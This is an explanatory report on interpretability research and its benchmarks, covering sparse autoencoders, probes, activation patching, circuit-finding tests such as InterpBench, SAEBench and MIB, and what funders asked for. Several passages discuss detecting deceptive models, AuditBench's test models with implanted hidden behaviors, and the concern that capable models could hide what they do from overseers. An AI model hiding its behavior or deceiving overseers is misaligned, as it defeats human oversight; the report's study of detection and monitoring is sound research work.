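# Funder demand for standardized interpretability benchmarks

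## Interpretability methods and why they are hard to score

Interpretability methods try to explain a neural network's behavior by examining or changing its internal values. Researchers call these methods white-box, while black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number along the way, but the numbers are unlabeled, and no programmer wrote the procedure that turns them into a prediction.

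Safety is one of the main reasons for interpretability research. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, noted that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, so tests leave gaps that an explanation might help expose. They also found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to benchmark it. The problem remained in February 2025, when the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked researchers for benchmarks that would measure progress in understanding model internals.

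### Activations, probes, steering and circuits

Interpretability methods analyze activations, the lists of numbers a network computes at each layer for each token. When GPT-3 reads the word "prince", for example, each of its 96 layers outputs 12,288 numbers for that word.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a chosen concept. For instance, a researcher might train a probe to distinguish favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

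Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that tracked mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge.

Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal values with the value from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activation at one layer with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that layer carries information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching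 from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model stores the language of the prompt but reveal little about landmarks.

Researchers often use patching to look for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a tiny hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron responds to the combination by making "Prize" more likely. Researchers usually measure a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's task behavior that the circuit reproduces.

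Even in this toy case, the findings depend on the method. If the researcher inserts values from random words into a normal run, the word embeddings, the head and the neuron all prove necessary. If the researcher instead restores normal values one at a time in a run on random words, only the neuron is enough by itself to bring back "Prize". In real models, when researchers disable a head that matters for a task, a backup head sometimes takes over part of its work, so the disabled head looks less important than it was.

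### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons rarely stand for single concepts, so it is hard to explain a network one neuron at a time. *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. Researchers use the term "true features" for the directions the network itself uses.

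A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover them. It learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set, often called a dictionary. Each entry is a latent and ideally stands for one concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, which has two parts and a training objective.

The encoder takes the activation x and computes a strength for every latent:

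h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

Here W_E is a matrix and b_E a list of offsets, both of which the SAE learns. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, and a latent with a strength of zero is inactive. The decoder then multiplies each active latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The columns of W_D are the directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction of the original activation. Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

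L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than the activation has numbers could copy its input to its output. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active at once, low. But a count changes in jumps, which leaves training no slope to follow, so they penalize the sum of strengths instead. The designers also hold each direction to a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions.

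*Explaining Taking Features Out of Superposition* describes a hypothetical activation for "prince" that consists of 2 parts "royal", 0.5 parts "male" and 3 parts "young". Suppose the activation has only four numbers, x = (1.3, 3.4, 0.4, 2.4), and the SAE has eight latents. The encoder computes eight scores, five of them negative. ReLU sets those five to zero, leaving three latents active.

| Latent | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
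|---|---|---|---|
| royal | 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) |
| male | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| young | 3 | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 1.8, 0, 2.4) |
| Reconstruction (sum) | | | (1.2, 3.4, 0.5, 2.4) |

Three of the eight latents are active, so L0 for this token is 3. The reconstruction misses the first and third numbers by 0.1 each, which gives a squared error of 0.02. The strengths add up to 5.5, so with λ at 0.01, the loss is 0.02 + 0.01 × 5.5 = 0.075.

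Dropping the "male" latent would reduce L0 to 2 but raise the squared error to 0.17, for a loss of 0.22, so training favors the three-latent description. But if λ is above 0.3, the two-latent description has the lower loss. So whether "male" belongs in the account of "prince" depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

Real SAEs are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations (100% is a perfect copy, and 0% is no better than always guessing the average). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero,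 so the researcher chooses L0 directly and doesn't need the penalty.

Researchers give the latents labels such as "royal" only after training. They look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly or, as Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, ask a language model what the texts have in common.

### Why the results are hard to score

The loss rewards accuracy and sparsity, but it has no term for whether a person can understand the latents or whether they match the concepts the model uses. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against them. Templeton and colleagues listed this problem among their work's limitations, under the heading "Inability to Evaluate". They wrote that they could study very precisely how to lower the loss, but that it was unclear whether a lower loss got at what they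 cared about.

In practice, researchers have mostly measured reconstruction at a given sparsity. They train SAEs of an old and a new design at several values of L0 and plot the reconstruction quality of each. If the new design reconstructs better at the same L0, they count it as an improvement.

Gao and colleagues showed in a footnote that an SAE could score perfectly on this measure and still teach researchers nothing about the model. A dictionary of unlimited size, with only one latent active at a time, could hold a separate direction for every activation the model ever produces. The activation for "prince" would have one latent, "princess" another, and "prince" in a different sentence a third. Reconstruction would be perfect and L0 would be 1, so no SAE could do better on the standard plot. Yet the dictionary would only list activations, without even showing that "prince" and "princess"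 have something in common.

No one trains an unlimited dictionary, so the case proves only that the measure can fail in principle. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar failure at a realistic ratio of dictionary size to activation size. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated artificial activations, each a weighted sum of about 20 directions. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, with the dictionary size and L0 set to the correct values. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as concepts do in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. Artificial data of this kind assumes that the superposition hypothesis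 is right, and a real model may be messier. Still, in this test, where the true directions were known, the reconstruction score did not reflect a roughly fivefold difference in how many of them the SAEs recovered.

A reconstruction score is also hard to interpret in absolute terms. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. On one common scale, which compares this damage with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros, the SAE preserved 98.2% of performance. But zeros do so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a model that predicted equally well, which was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

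Checking whether the latents look meaningful is also not enough. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that the feature responds to every "stop" was much too broad, but it still scored well on an automated test. *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* describes a series of imperfect proxies, in which the training loss stands in for L0 and reconstruction, these stand in for a person's impression that the latents make sense, and that impression stands in for the real goal of knowing how the model works.

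The harm from these gaps is hard to estimate, but one large team, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, has described its experience. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) it judged that its progress had been much slower than it could have been because it had tracked reconstruction and sparsity instead of performance on concrete tasks. It had found designs with lower error, but could not tell what the remaining error meant for what an SAE could do. This is a judgment in hindsight, not the result of a controlled comparison.

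### What a benchmark can measure

A benchmark tests every method on the same tasks with the same scoring rule. The designer still has to decide what the score should measure, and there are three main options.

One way to score an interpretability method is by its agreement with ground truth, meaning the correct answer about a network's internals. Ground truth exists only where someone built it in. For example, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a set of artificial activations with known feature directions. One of its scores is the average similarity between a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) directions and the true ones under the best possible pairing, where 1 is a perfect match. This score measures exactly what it appears to measure, but on data far removed from a real language model. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that artificial features correspond to no concept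 in natural language, so they cannot show whether a method for explaining latents in words works.

Another option is a proxy metric, a measurable property that stands in for the quality of interest. Reconstruction, L0 and circuit faithfulness are all proxy metrics. Gao and colleagues added another by assembling 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on concepts that a good SAE should have found, and checking how well the best single latent did on each. The test takes little compute but, as they acknowledged, relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural to a model. The benchmark suites SAEBench, for sparse autoencoders, and MIB, which includes tests for finding circuits, rely largely on proxies. Chanin argues that a proxy can still be judged by its behavior. Its score should rise with true quality where that is known, should not fall as an SAE trains, and should stay the same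 when the measurement is repeated.

The remaining option is to measure uplift, which is how much a tool improves an investigator's success on a task someone needs done. In a typical experiment, researchers train a behavior into a test model, called an implanted behavior, and score investigators with and without the tool on finding it. The comparison is only as good as its baseline, the simpler or cheaper method that a new method must beat to be worth using. Showing that an SAE helps an investigator find a hidden behavior means little if the investigator could have found it just as fast by reading the model's answers. Doshi-Velez and Kim regarded experiments with real people on real tasks as strong evidence because they directly test what the system is for, but warned that they are slow and demanding to run.

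That expense makes proxies attractive, but it also explains why few people have checked them. Doshi-Velez and Kim held that proxies suit methods that experiments with people have already shown to be valuable, and they described choosing the best proxies for each application as an open problem. They proposed a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell would record how well the method served the task. They conceded that filling it would be costly because each cell needs its own experiment. For language models, most of that table is still empty. The question for the rest of this report is how well agreement with ground truth and good scores on proxy metrics predict uplift.

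## What funders asked for and what they paid for

Funders have asked interpretability researchers for different kinds of evidence. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks of intermediate progress, which researchers can build from ground truth or proxy metrics. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, asked for tools that detect deception better than methods without access to a model's internals. This request is much closer to a demand for uplift. Researchers built the earliest of today's benchmarks before the 2025 call could have funded any work, in some cases with Open Philanthropy's money.

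### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy invited interpretability proposals in a 2021 call. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas but cautioned that the list leaned toward topics its evaluators knew and did not rank what mattered most for safety. It also described the call as partly an experiment to find out how much funding researchers wanted.

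Interpretability benchmarks were one of the 21 areas. In a separate guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025; "TAIS" is short for technical AI safety), Open Philanthropy set out what it wanted in each area. It blamed slow progress in interpretability on researchers' disagreement over how to measure progress and how much evidence a claim about a model's internal computation needs.

A benchmark helps more with measurement than with evidence. Suppose two teams propose different circuits for the same task, one with a faithfulness of 80% and the other 60%. The teams can use a benchmark that scores faithfulness to see which circuit did better, but not to decide whether 80% is enough to claim that they have found how the model performs the task.

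Open Philanthropy drew an analogy with AI capabilities, where similar disputes had led to high-quality benchmarks. Those benchmarks provided a standard measure of progress and clear targets for developers. The analogy is a good argument for common tasks and scoring rules, but it is imperfect because nobody knows the right description of what happens inside a model, whereas the writer of a mathematics exam knows the right answers. Using a benchmark as a target can also make it a worse measure, because once researchers design their methods to reach it, the score can rise for reasons unrelated to understanding.

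The stated aim was modest. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks for "measuring and catalyzing intermediate progress in understanding model internals", meaning progress that falls short of a proven safety use. It gave two examples of projects:

- A team could argue for an intermediate goal and then turn it into a benchmark. The goal could come from theory or from a practical application. For instance, a team interested in removing dangerous knowledge from a model might start by testing whether a method can locate that knowledge.
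- A team could build a collection of networks that each carry out a known algorithm, and score methods on whether they identify it. The guide's model for this was InterpBench, a set of small networks released in 2024, though the funder wanted networks with more realistic internals.

The guide listed mandatory eligibility criteria for most other areas. For interpretability benchmarks, it listed only optional criteria, which applied only to networks with known algorithms. Applicants had to argue for an intermediate goal but did not have to show that a method's score would predict the method's usefulness.

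### Benchmarks in the rest of the call

Open Philanthropy starred eight of the 21 areas to show that it was especially eager to fund them. Interpretability benchmarks were not among them. Of the seven areas under model transparency, it starred only the application of white-box techniques to real tasks, such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave. It explained that real-world applications of interpretability had been limited so far, and that it knew of few cases where interpretability methods outperformed black-box ones.

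Four of the transparency areas dealt with benchmarks, each in a different way.

| Research area | Star | What a proposal had to include | Part that benchmarks played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Yes | Comparison with the strongest white-box and black-box baselines | Optional: turn the project's metrics into a reproducible benchmark |
| Activation monitoring (probes) | No | Comparison with strong baselines | Example project: rigorous benchmarks of probe quality |
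| Finding feature representations | No | A named weakness of sparse autoencoders or similar methods to address | Optional: compare the new method with existing ones on SAEBench |
| Interpretability benchmarks | No | No listed requirement | The purpose of the project |

Open Philanthropy set a demanding baseline requirement because it already knew of white-box methods that had failed to outperform black-box ones. It cited work by Durmus and colleagues, in which steering with SAE latents was no better than careful prompting at reducing a model's bias. Open Philanthropy still allowed methods that did not beat the baseline on their own, since combining white-box and black-box techniques might work better than using either alone.

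For probes, the right baseline depended on how many labeled examples the researchers had. With plenty of labels, they should compare the probe with a copy of the model fine-tuned (trained further) on the same labels to act as a classifier. With few labels, they could compare it with a model that was only prompted to classify. Matching the baseline to the number of labels keeps the comparison fair, because a probe trained on thousands of labeled lies has an obvious advantage over a model given none. One suggested project was to collect several datasets of the same bad behavior, such as lying, train probes on a few of them, and test the probes on the rest. This would be close to a practical use, since a monitor has to catch lies that differ from the ones in its training data.

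The tension is clearest in the guide's advice on finding feature representations. Open Philanthropy suggested that researchers compare new techniques with existing ones on suitable SAEBench tests. In the same list, it warned against "hill-climbing", meaning raising an established metric through small changes to an existing technique. It did not rule out thoughtful modifications of SAEs but, other things being equal, preferred methods that differed more.

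In practice, the funder's wish for a common benchmark worked against its wish for more variety. A standard benchmark makes small improvements easy to demonstrate and publish, while a very different method may not fit the tests. SAEBench scores only sparse autoencoders, so a researcher who abandons them loses the easiest way to show progress. In principle, a team can still follow both pieces of advice by developing a new method for independent reasons and using SAEBench only as a final check.

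Open Philanthropy raised the same worry in its advice on toy models, which are small, simplified networks that researchers study in place of large ones. It noted that one fully explained network had become a valuable test bed for new techniques, and that researchers might now overfit to it by developing techniques that work only on that network and its close relatives. Its remedy was to pay for a wider range of explained networks. A benchmark designer can similarly add tasks, but each one makes the benchmark more expensive to build and run.

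### The argument for intermediate goals

Open Philanthropy argued for intermediate goals because it thought that current interpretability techniques could not achieve many of the safety goals in its guide, as their explanations were not faithful enough to the models. If so, researchers would learn little from a benchmark made up only of those safety goals. If ten methods each searched 20 test models for hidden behaviors and none found any, researchers could not tell a method that was nearly good enough from one that was worthless. They could use an easier task, such as identifying a known algorithm in a small network, to rank the ten methods and see whether they had improved since last year.

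Open Philanthropy thought that many of today's safety techniques would break down as AI systems became more capable, because most of them depend on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers. For example, reading a model's answers works less well if the model can hide what it is doing. A white-box method that performs worse than black-box methods today could therefore become valuable later, and a funder that judged methods only by how useful they are now might abandon it too early.

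One of the starred areas was a bet of this kind. It aimed to estimate how often a model would produce a harmful output so rare that random testing would almost never reveal it. Wu and Hilton had compared two approaches. Importance sampling, a black-box technique, concentrates the search on inputs that are more likely to trigger the output. Activation extrapolation estimates the probability from patterns in the model's activations. Importance sampling did better, but Open Philanthropy was more excited about activation extrapolation because it might keep working for behaviors too rare for importance sampling to find.

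The guide also suggested testing such a method on events that researchers can still count by brute force. If an output occurs once in a million tries, a researcher who runs 100 million random inputs will see it about 100 times and can compare that rate with the method's estimate. If it occurs once in a quadrillion tries, the researcher can't run this check and has to assume that a method that was accurate at one in a million is also accurate for much rarer events. That assumption could be wrong, but the method is at least estimating the same quantity in both cases, the probability of an output.

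Most intermediate goals in interpretability are less closely tied to their purpose. Recovering an algorithm from a small network is a different task from finding a hidden loyalty in a large model, and success at one may not carry over to the other. Researchers also can't learn whether an intermediate score predicts usefulness unless they have methods that differ in usefulness. If all ten methods in the earlier example find nothing, no intermediate score can correlate with what they find. Intermediate goals are therefore hardest to validate when researchers need them most, and a team may follow one for a long time before discovering that it was a poor guide. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers came to believe that this had happened to them with reconstruction and sparsity.

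In its guide, Open Philanthropy also asked for research into why current techniques for white-box applications fail at specific tasks. For example, a team might try and fail to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then find that its method missed some of the places where the knowledge was stored. Reaching those places would be an intermediate goal with a known connection to a real task. Such a goal is better supported than one chosen from theory alone, though achieving it might not be enough to complete the task.

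### Schmidt Sciences' 2026 calls

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 interpretability call offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for one to three years of work, with a deadline of May 26. The funder described the program as a pilot and said it might invest significantly more if the pilot showed signs of meaningful progress.

Schmidt Sciences wanted to know whether interpretability methods could detect deceptive behavior in language models and steer the models' reasoning to eliminate it. It wanted successful tools to work in realistic cases and move "beyond typical academic benchmarks". Open Philanthropy had required applicants for white-box applications to compare their methods with baselines that have no access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that outperform such baselines. It also said it was interested in negative results, such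 as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods inspired by interpretability.

A project that changed how an SAE is trained and raised the SAE's scores on SAEBench could qualify under Open Philanthropy's guide, though it risked looking like hill-climbing. Schmidt Sciences excluded research on SAE training objectives unless the team also measured the effect on monitoring or steering. It also excluded general-purpose auditing techniques unless the project explicitly assessed their value for dealing with deception.

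These rules reflected a more hopeful view of existing methods. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy wrote that, as far as it knew, probes and similar monitors had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences called supervised probing the best current method for detecting deceptive behavior. If probes already succeed on some realistic cases, a benchmark of such cases can rank them, and the argument for intermediate goals is much weaker, at least for this task. Schmidt Sciences acknowledged that nobody had a universal detector of deception or could reliably steer a model to be completely truthful. A test that current methods pass only some of the time is useful because it leaves room to measure improvement.

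Schmidt Sciences counted a behavior as deceptive when what a model says or does contradicts what it internally represents as true or best. A researcher can look up whether an answer is false, but it is much harder to establish that the model represented the correct answer while giving the wrong one, rather than being mistaken. Scoring a deception detector by this definition therefore requires some ground truth about the model's internals, which interpretability benchmarks have lacked from the start.

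One way around the problem is a contest. Schmidt Sciences announced one on *AI Interpretability*, the page for its wider program, in which red teams and blue teams compete over how to detect deceptive reasoning or communication. The blue teams have to reveal deceptive behaviors they don't know about in advance, so they can't tune their tools to produce the expected answer. This directly tests whether a tool works in practice, but it is slower than running a script such as SAEBench's, and harder to repeat because investigators who have learned the answer can't take the same test again.

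A second call from Schmidt Sciences, on the science of trustworthy AI, came closest to asking whether benchmark scores predict anything useful. It had a deadline of May 17, 2026, offered grants of up to $5 million or more, and covered risks from advanced AI in general. The funder listed benchmarks without a credible argument for their validity among the common reasons for rejecting a proposal. Its examples of what such an argument could address were construct validity (whether a score measures what its name implies), predictive validity (whether the score forecasts some other outcome, such as whether a tool will help an investigator find a hidden behavior), and robustness under optimization pressure (whether the score stays informative after people start trying to raise it).

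Open Philanthropy had raised the last of these concerns in its warning about hill-climbing, but it had not made any of them a condition for funding a benchmark. Schmidt Sciences set a stricter standard by treating a missing validity argument as a defect in the proposal. Still, an argument doesn't show that a score predicts an outcome. That takes experiments, which a team can usually run only after it has the money.

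### Whether the calls produced the benchmarks

The dates and acknowledgements of five works allow a partial test of the simple account that funders asked for benchmarks and researchers then built them. Three of the works are InterpBench, SAEBench and *MIB* (2025). The fourth, *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, released 56 language models with hidden behaviors. The fifth is Chanin's audit of SAEBench, which tested the benchmark's reliability.

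| Work | Date | Support or affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| InterpBench | 2024 | AI Safety Support, Long-Term Future Fund; computing from FAR AI; part of MATS |
| SAEBench | December 2024 | Open Philanthropy; computing grant from Lambda; part of MATS |
| MIB | April 2025 | Open Philanthropy grants to four authors; nine other funders |
| AuditBench | February 2026 | Authors at Anthropic, the Anthropic Fellows Program, MATS and the University of Freiburg |
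| Audit of SAEBench | May 2026 | EPSRC (a British public research council), MATS |

MATS, which appears in four of the five rows, is the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, where early-career researchers work on AI safety projects under experienced mentors.

SAEBench, which Open Philanthropy recommended in the guide, came out two months before the 2025 call, so the call cannot have caused it. But Karvonen and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy for a grant that supported the work, so the funder was helping to pay for this kind of benchmark before it publicly asked for more. The acknowledgement doesn't give the grant's size or terms, so it is unclear from it whether Open Philanthropy chose to fund a benchmark or funded researchers who then decided to build one.

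InterpBench also predated the call. It credited other funders, and Open Philanthropy then cited it as an example for applicants to extend, so an existing benchmark helped shape the funder's request. Open Philanthropy also cited papers by interpretability researchers to show that the field lacked agreed measures and standards of evidence. Karvonen and colleagues similarly objected that most earlier work on SAEs had relied on proxy metrics of unclear practical relevance. Researchers were asking for better measurement before Open Philanthropy made it a research area, and the funder had consulted technical advisors when it drew up its list of areas.

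The timing of MIB also suggests that its funding came before the call, though the dates are closer. Open Philanthropy expected to take up to two weeks to answer an initial 300-word application, and then roughly two months to decide on a full proposal. Someone who applied at the start of February would normally have received a decision in mid-April at the earliest. MIB appeared that month and already compared many methods on four language models. The call could hardly have paid for the original benchmark, though it might have paid for later additions.

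The acknowledgements in *MIB* also list, by initials, which authors each grant supported. Open Philanthropy's money went to A.G., Y.B., N.P. and D.B. The initials A.G. match those of Atticus Geiger, whose research on how concepts correspond to parts of a network underlies one half of the benchmark. Open Philanthropy separately recommended a two-year grant of $737,000 to a research group for work that Geiger leads. The stated purposes were interpretability research, open-source course materials and a mentorship program. A benchmark could count as interpretability research, but the grant description doesn't mention MIB or any other benchmark. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy supported people who build benchmarks, but weak evidence that they built them because the funder wanted them, particularly since the project also had funding from other sources, including OpenAI, Google, Apple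 and the European Union.

AuditBench came out a year after the call, so the call could have influenced it. It is closer to the starred area of white-box applications than to the unstarred one of benchmarks, because it measures how much each tool helps an investigator and compares white-box tools with black-box ones. But Sheshadri and colleagues said they built it because AI developers need to audit their models for hidden behaviors before release, and earlier studies had provided too few test models to support general conclusions about which tools work. Several of those studies came from Anthropic, where some of the AuditBench authors worked, and the benchmark was also presented on the company's alignment blog in March 2026. Anthropic's own need for audits is enough to explain the project.

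Schmidt Sciences' interpretability call came too late to have paid for AuditBench or for the audit of SAEBench, which Chanin published in May with support from EPSRC and MATS. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) notified the university's scientists of the funding on March 25, and Schmidt Sciences planned to announce its decisions in the summer. Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, ended the audit paper by asking for better SAE benchmarks, fifteen months after Open Philanthropy had recommended the suite to applicants.

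Acknowledgements are an imperfect guide to who paid for what. They seldom give amounts, and a program such as MATS can pass on money from donors whom the authors never name. They also don't record influence without a grant, as when a researcher may have chosen a topic because a large funder called it important. Measuring the effect of the 2025 call would require knowing which benchmark proposals Open Philanthropy received, which it funded, and what the applicants would have worked on otherwise.

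## Tests on networks whose workings are known in advance

Language models offer no ground truth for checking an interpretability method, so researchers can instead build a network that runs an algorithm of their choice and test whether the method recovers it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small networks of this kind for *InterpBench*.

### How InterpBench builds in a circuit

All but one of the networks start as a short program in RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A tool called Tracr compiles the program into a transformer's weights. The compiled network runs the program, but most of its weights and activations are zero, which makes it very unlike a trained network. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to copy the compiled networks' intermediate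 steps as well as their answers.

The training uses the same swap as activation patching. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso explain it in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024) with a program that adds three numbers. The program first computes a + b and then adds c, and the researchers assign the first step to one attention head. They run the network on 5, 5 and 1 and save that head's output, which should represent 10. Then they run it on 1, 2 and 3 and insert the saved output. A network that follows the program should answer 13 instead of 6, and training penalizes any other answer.

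This penalty doesn't stop other heads from taking part in the sum. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks with this penalty and an ordinary one for wrong answers, components outside the intended circuit affected the output. They prevented this by also swapping the activations of those components and penalizing the network if its answer moved away from 6. They trained their 16 main networks until each passed both kinds of swap 100% of the time on held-out inputs.

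When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations outside the built-in circuits with zeros instead of values from other inputs, some answers changed. They acknowledged that the circuits might not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement.

### How InterpBench scores a recovered circuit

A method that searches for circuits classifies each edge, or connection between components, as inside or outside the circuit. Most methods have a setting that makes them stricter or more lenient. Gupta and colleagues vary this setting and record the share of true edges and the share of false edges that the method keeps. They plot one share against the other and use the area under the curve as the score. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

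Suppose a network has two true edges and four false ones, and a method ranks them from most to least likely as true, false, true, false, false, false. The area under the ROC curve is the share of true-false pairs that the method ranks correctly. The first true edge ranks above all four false ones and the second above three, so the area is 7/8, or 0.875.

On InterpBench, ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts of the network to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, had shown no significant difference between the two. The InterpBench result may partly reflect how its networks were made. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change inside the network. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in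 their networks, possibly because they had trained them to pass every swap. A gradient-based method could therefore score badly on InterpBench and still work well on an ordinary model. However, one such method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients do not make every gradient-based method perform badly.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler score for 16 of the networks, which adds the number of edges a method wrongly includes to the number it misses. The paper's new method, CircuitLasso, wrongly included 0.44 edges per network and missed 1.90, while EAP-IG wrongly included 0.54 and missed 1.65. The totals are close (2.34 and 2.19), so the better choice depends on which error matters more. The paper treats wrongly included edges as the worse error in practice. For someone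 auditing a model for dangerous behavior, a missed edge could be worse, because it might hide part of the mechanism.

### The criticism of InterpBench and later work

In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy objected that InterpBench assigns each step of the algorithm to a separate component. A method gets full marks for identifying the right attention head, and one that could also separate two computations inside a head would score no higher, although components of real models often perform several functions. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmark builders to impose as little structure as possible and leave the rest "up to the model", so that the benchmark would not just reinforce the assumptions behind today's popular methods. It also wanted more realistic algorithms and suggested training one network to run many algorithms at once.

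Anders and Garriga-Alonso had already tried this in 2024. They trained networks in which several circuits run through the same MLP, the block of neurons in a layer, and a token at the start of the input selects the task. They hoped that single neurons would take on several roles, but ran out of time to check this or to train SAEs on the networks. They also pointed out that if an SAE doesn't find the expected features in any such test, the SAE may be bad, or the training may have failed to put the features there.

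In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) used a more realistic network, the pretrained language model GPT-2-large, and trained it to carry the internal variables of a compiled program for one of three tasks: checking brackets, counting letters or adding numbers. Accuracy was at least 95% on inputs like those in training. Disturbing the part of the activations that held the program's variables reduced performance much more than disturbing random directions, so the model was using those variables. But on sequences three times as long, the letter counter's accuracy fell to 2.8%, although the bracket checker's was still 98.5%. A benchmark built this way would have a dependable answer key only for inputs like those in training. They proposed such a benchmark but did not run one.

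Research on decomposing a network's weights, instead of its activations, most directly addresses the objection about components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tests a decomposition method on three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons, so the functions must share neurons. The method recovered the known mechanisms with a small error. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), researchers trained a toy network, then worked out how it computes several functions with overlapping sets of neurons. They plan to use their explanation as the answer key for testing other methods. The network learned its own structure, as Open Philanthropy wanted, but the key's accuracy depends on the researchers' analysis. The functions are also very simple, each applying ReLU to a single number.

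Other researchers have extended InterpBench while keeping one step per component. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds a label for what each component does, in order to score the explanations that AI agents write. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applies the InterpBench training procedure to 30 more programs and keeps only the eight networks that passed its checks. If most attempts fail even for short programs, builders may struggle to use the same procedure to meet Open Philanthropy's request for realistic algorithms.

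### Board-game models

Another option is to train a network in the ordinary way on a subject where researchers know the facts. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The transcripts list only moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which suggests it tracks the board. For chess, the researchers listed 768 possible facts about the board, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "a white knight is on f3".

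The table gives each technique's best result on two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the average of how well the best latent for each fact detects that fact. Board reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some fact.

| Score | SAE on an untrained network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
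|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The probes, which were trained on the correct labels, show that the activations contain almost all the facts. The SAEs captured much of this information, but seldom with one latent per fact. That could be a failure of the SAEs, or the network may represent the board differently, for example by common arrangements of several pieces. The researchers know the facts of the game but not which concepts the network represents, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their scores depend on which facts they chose to list.

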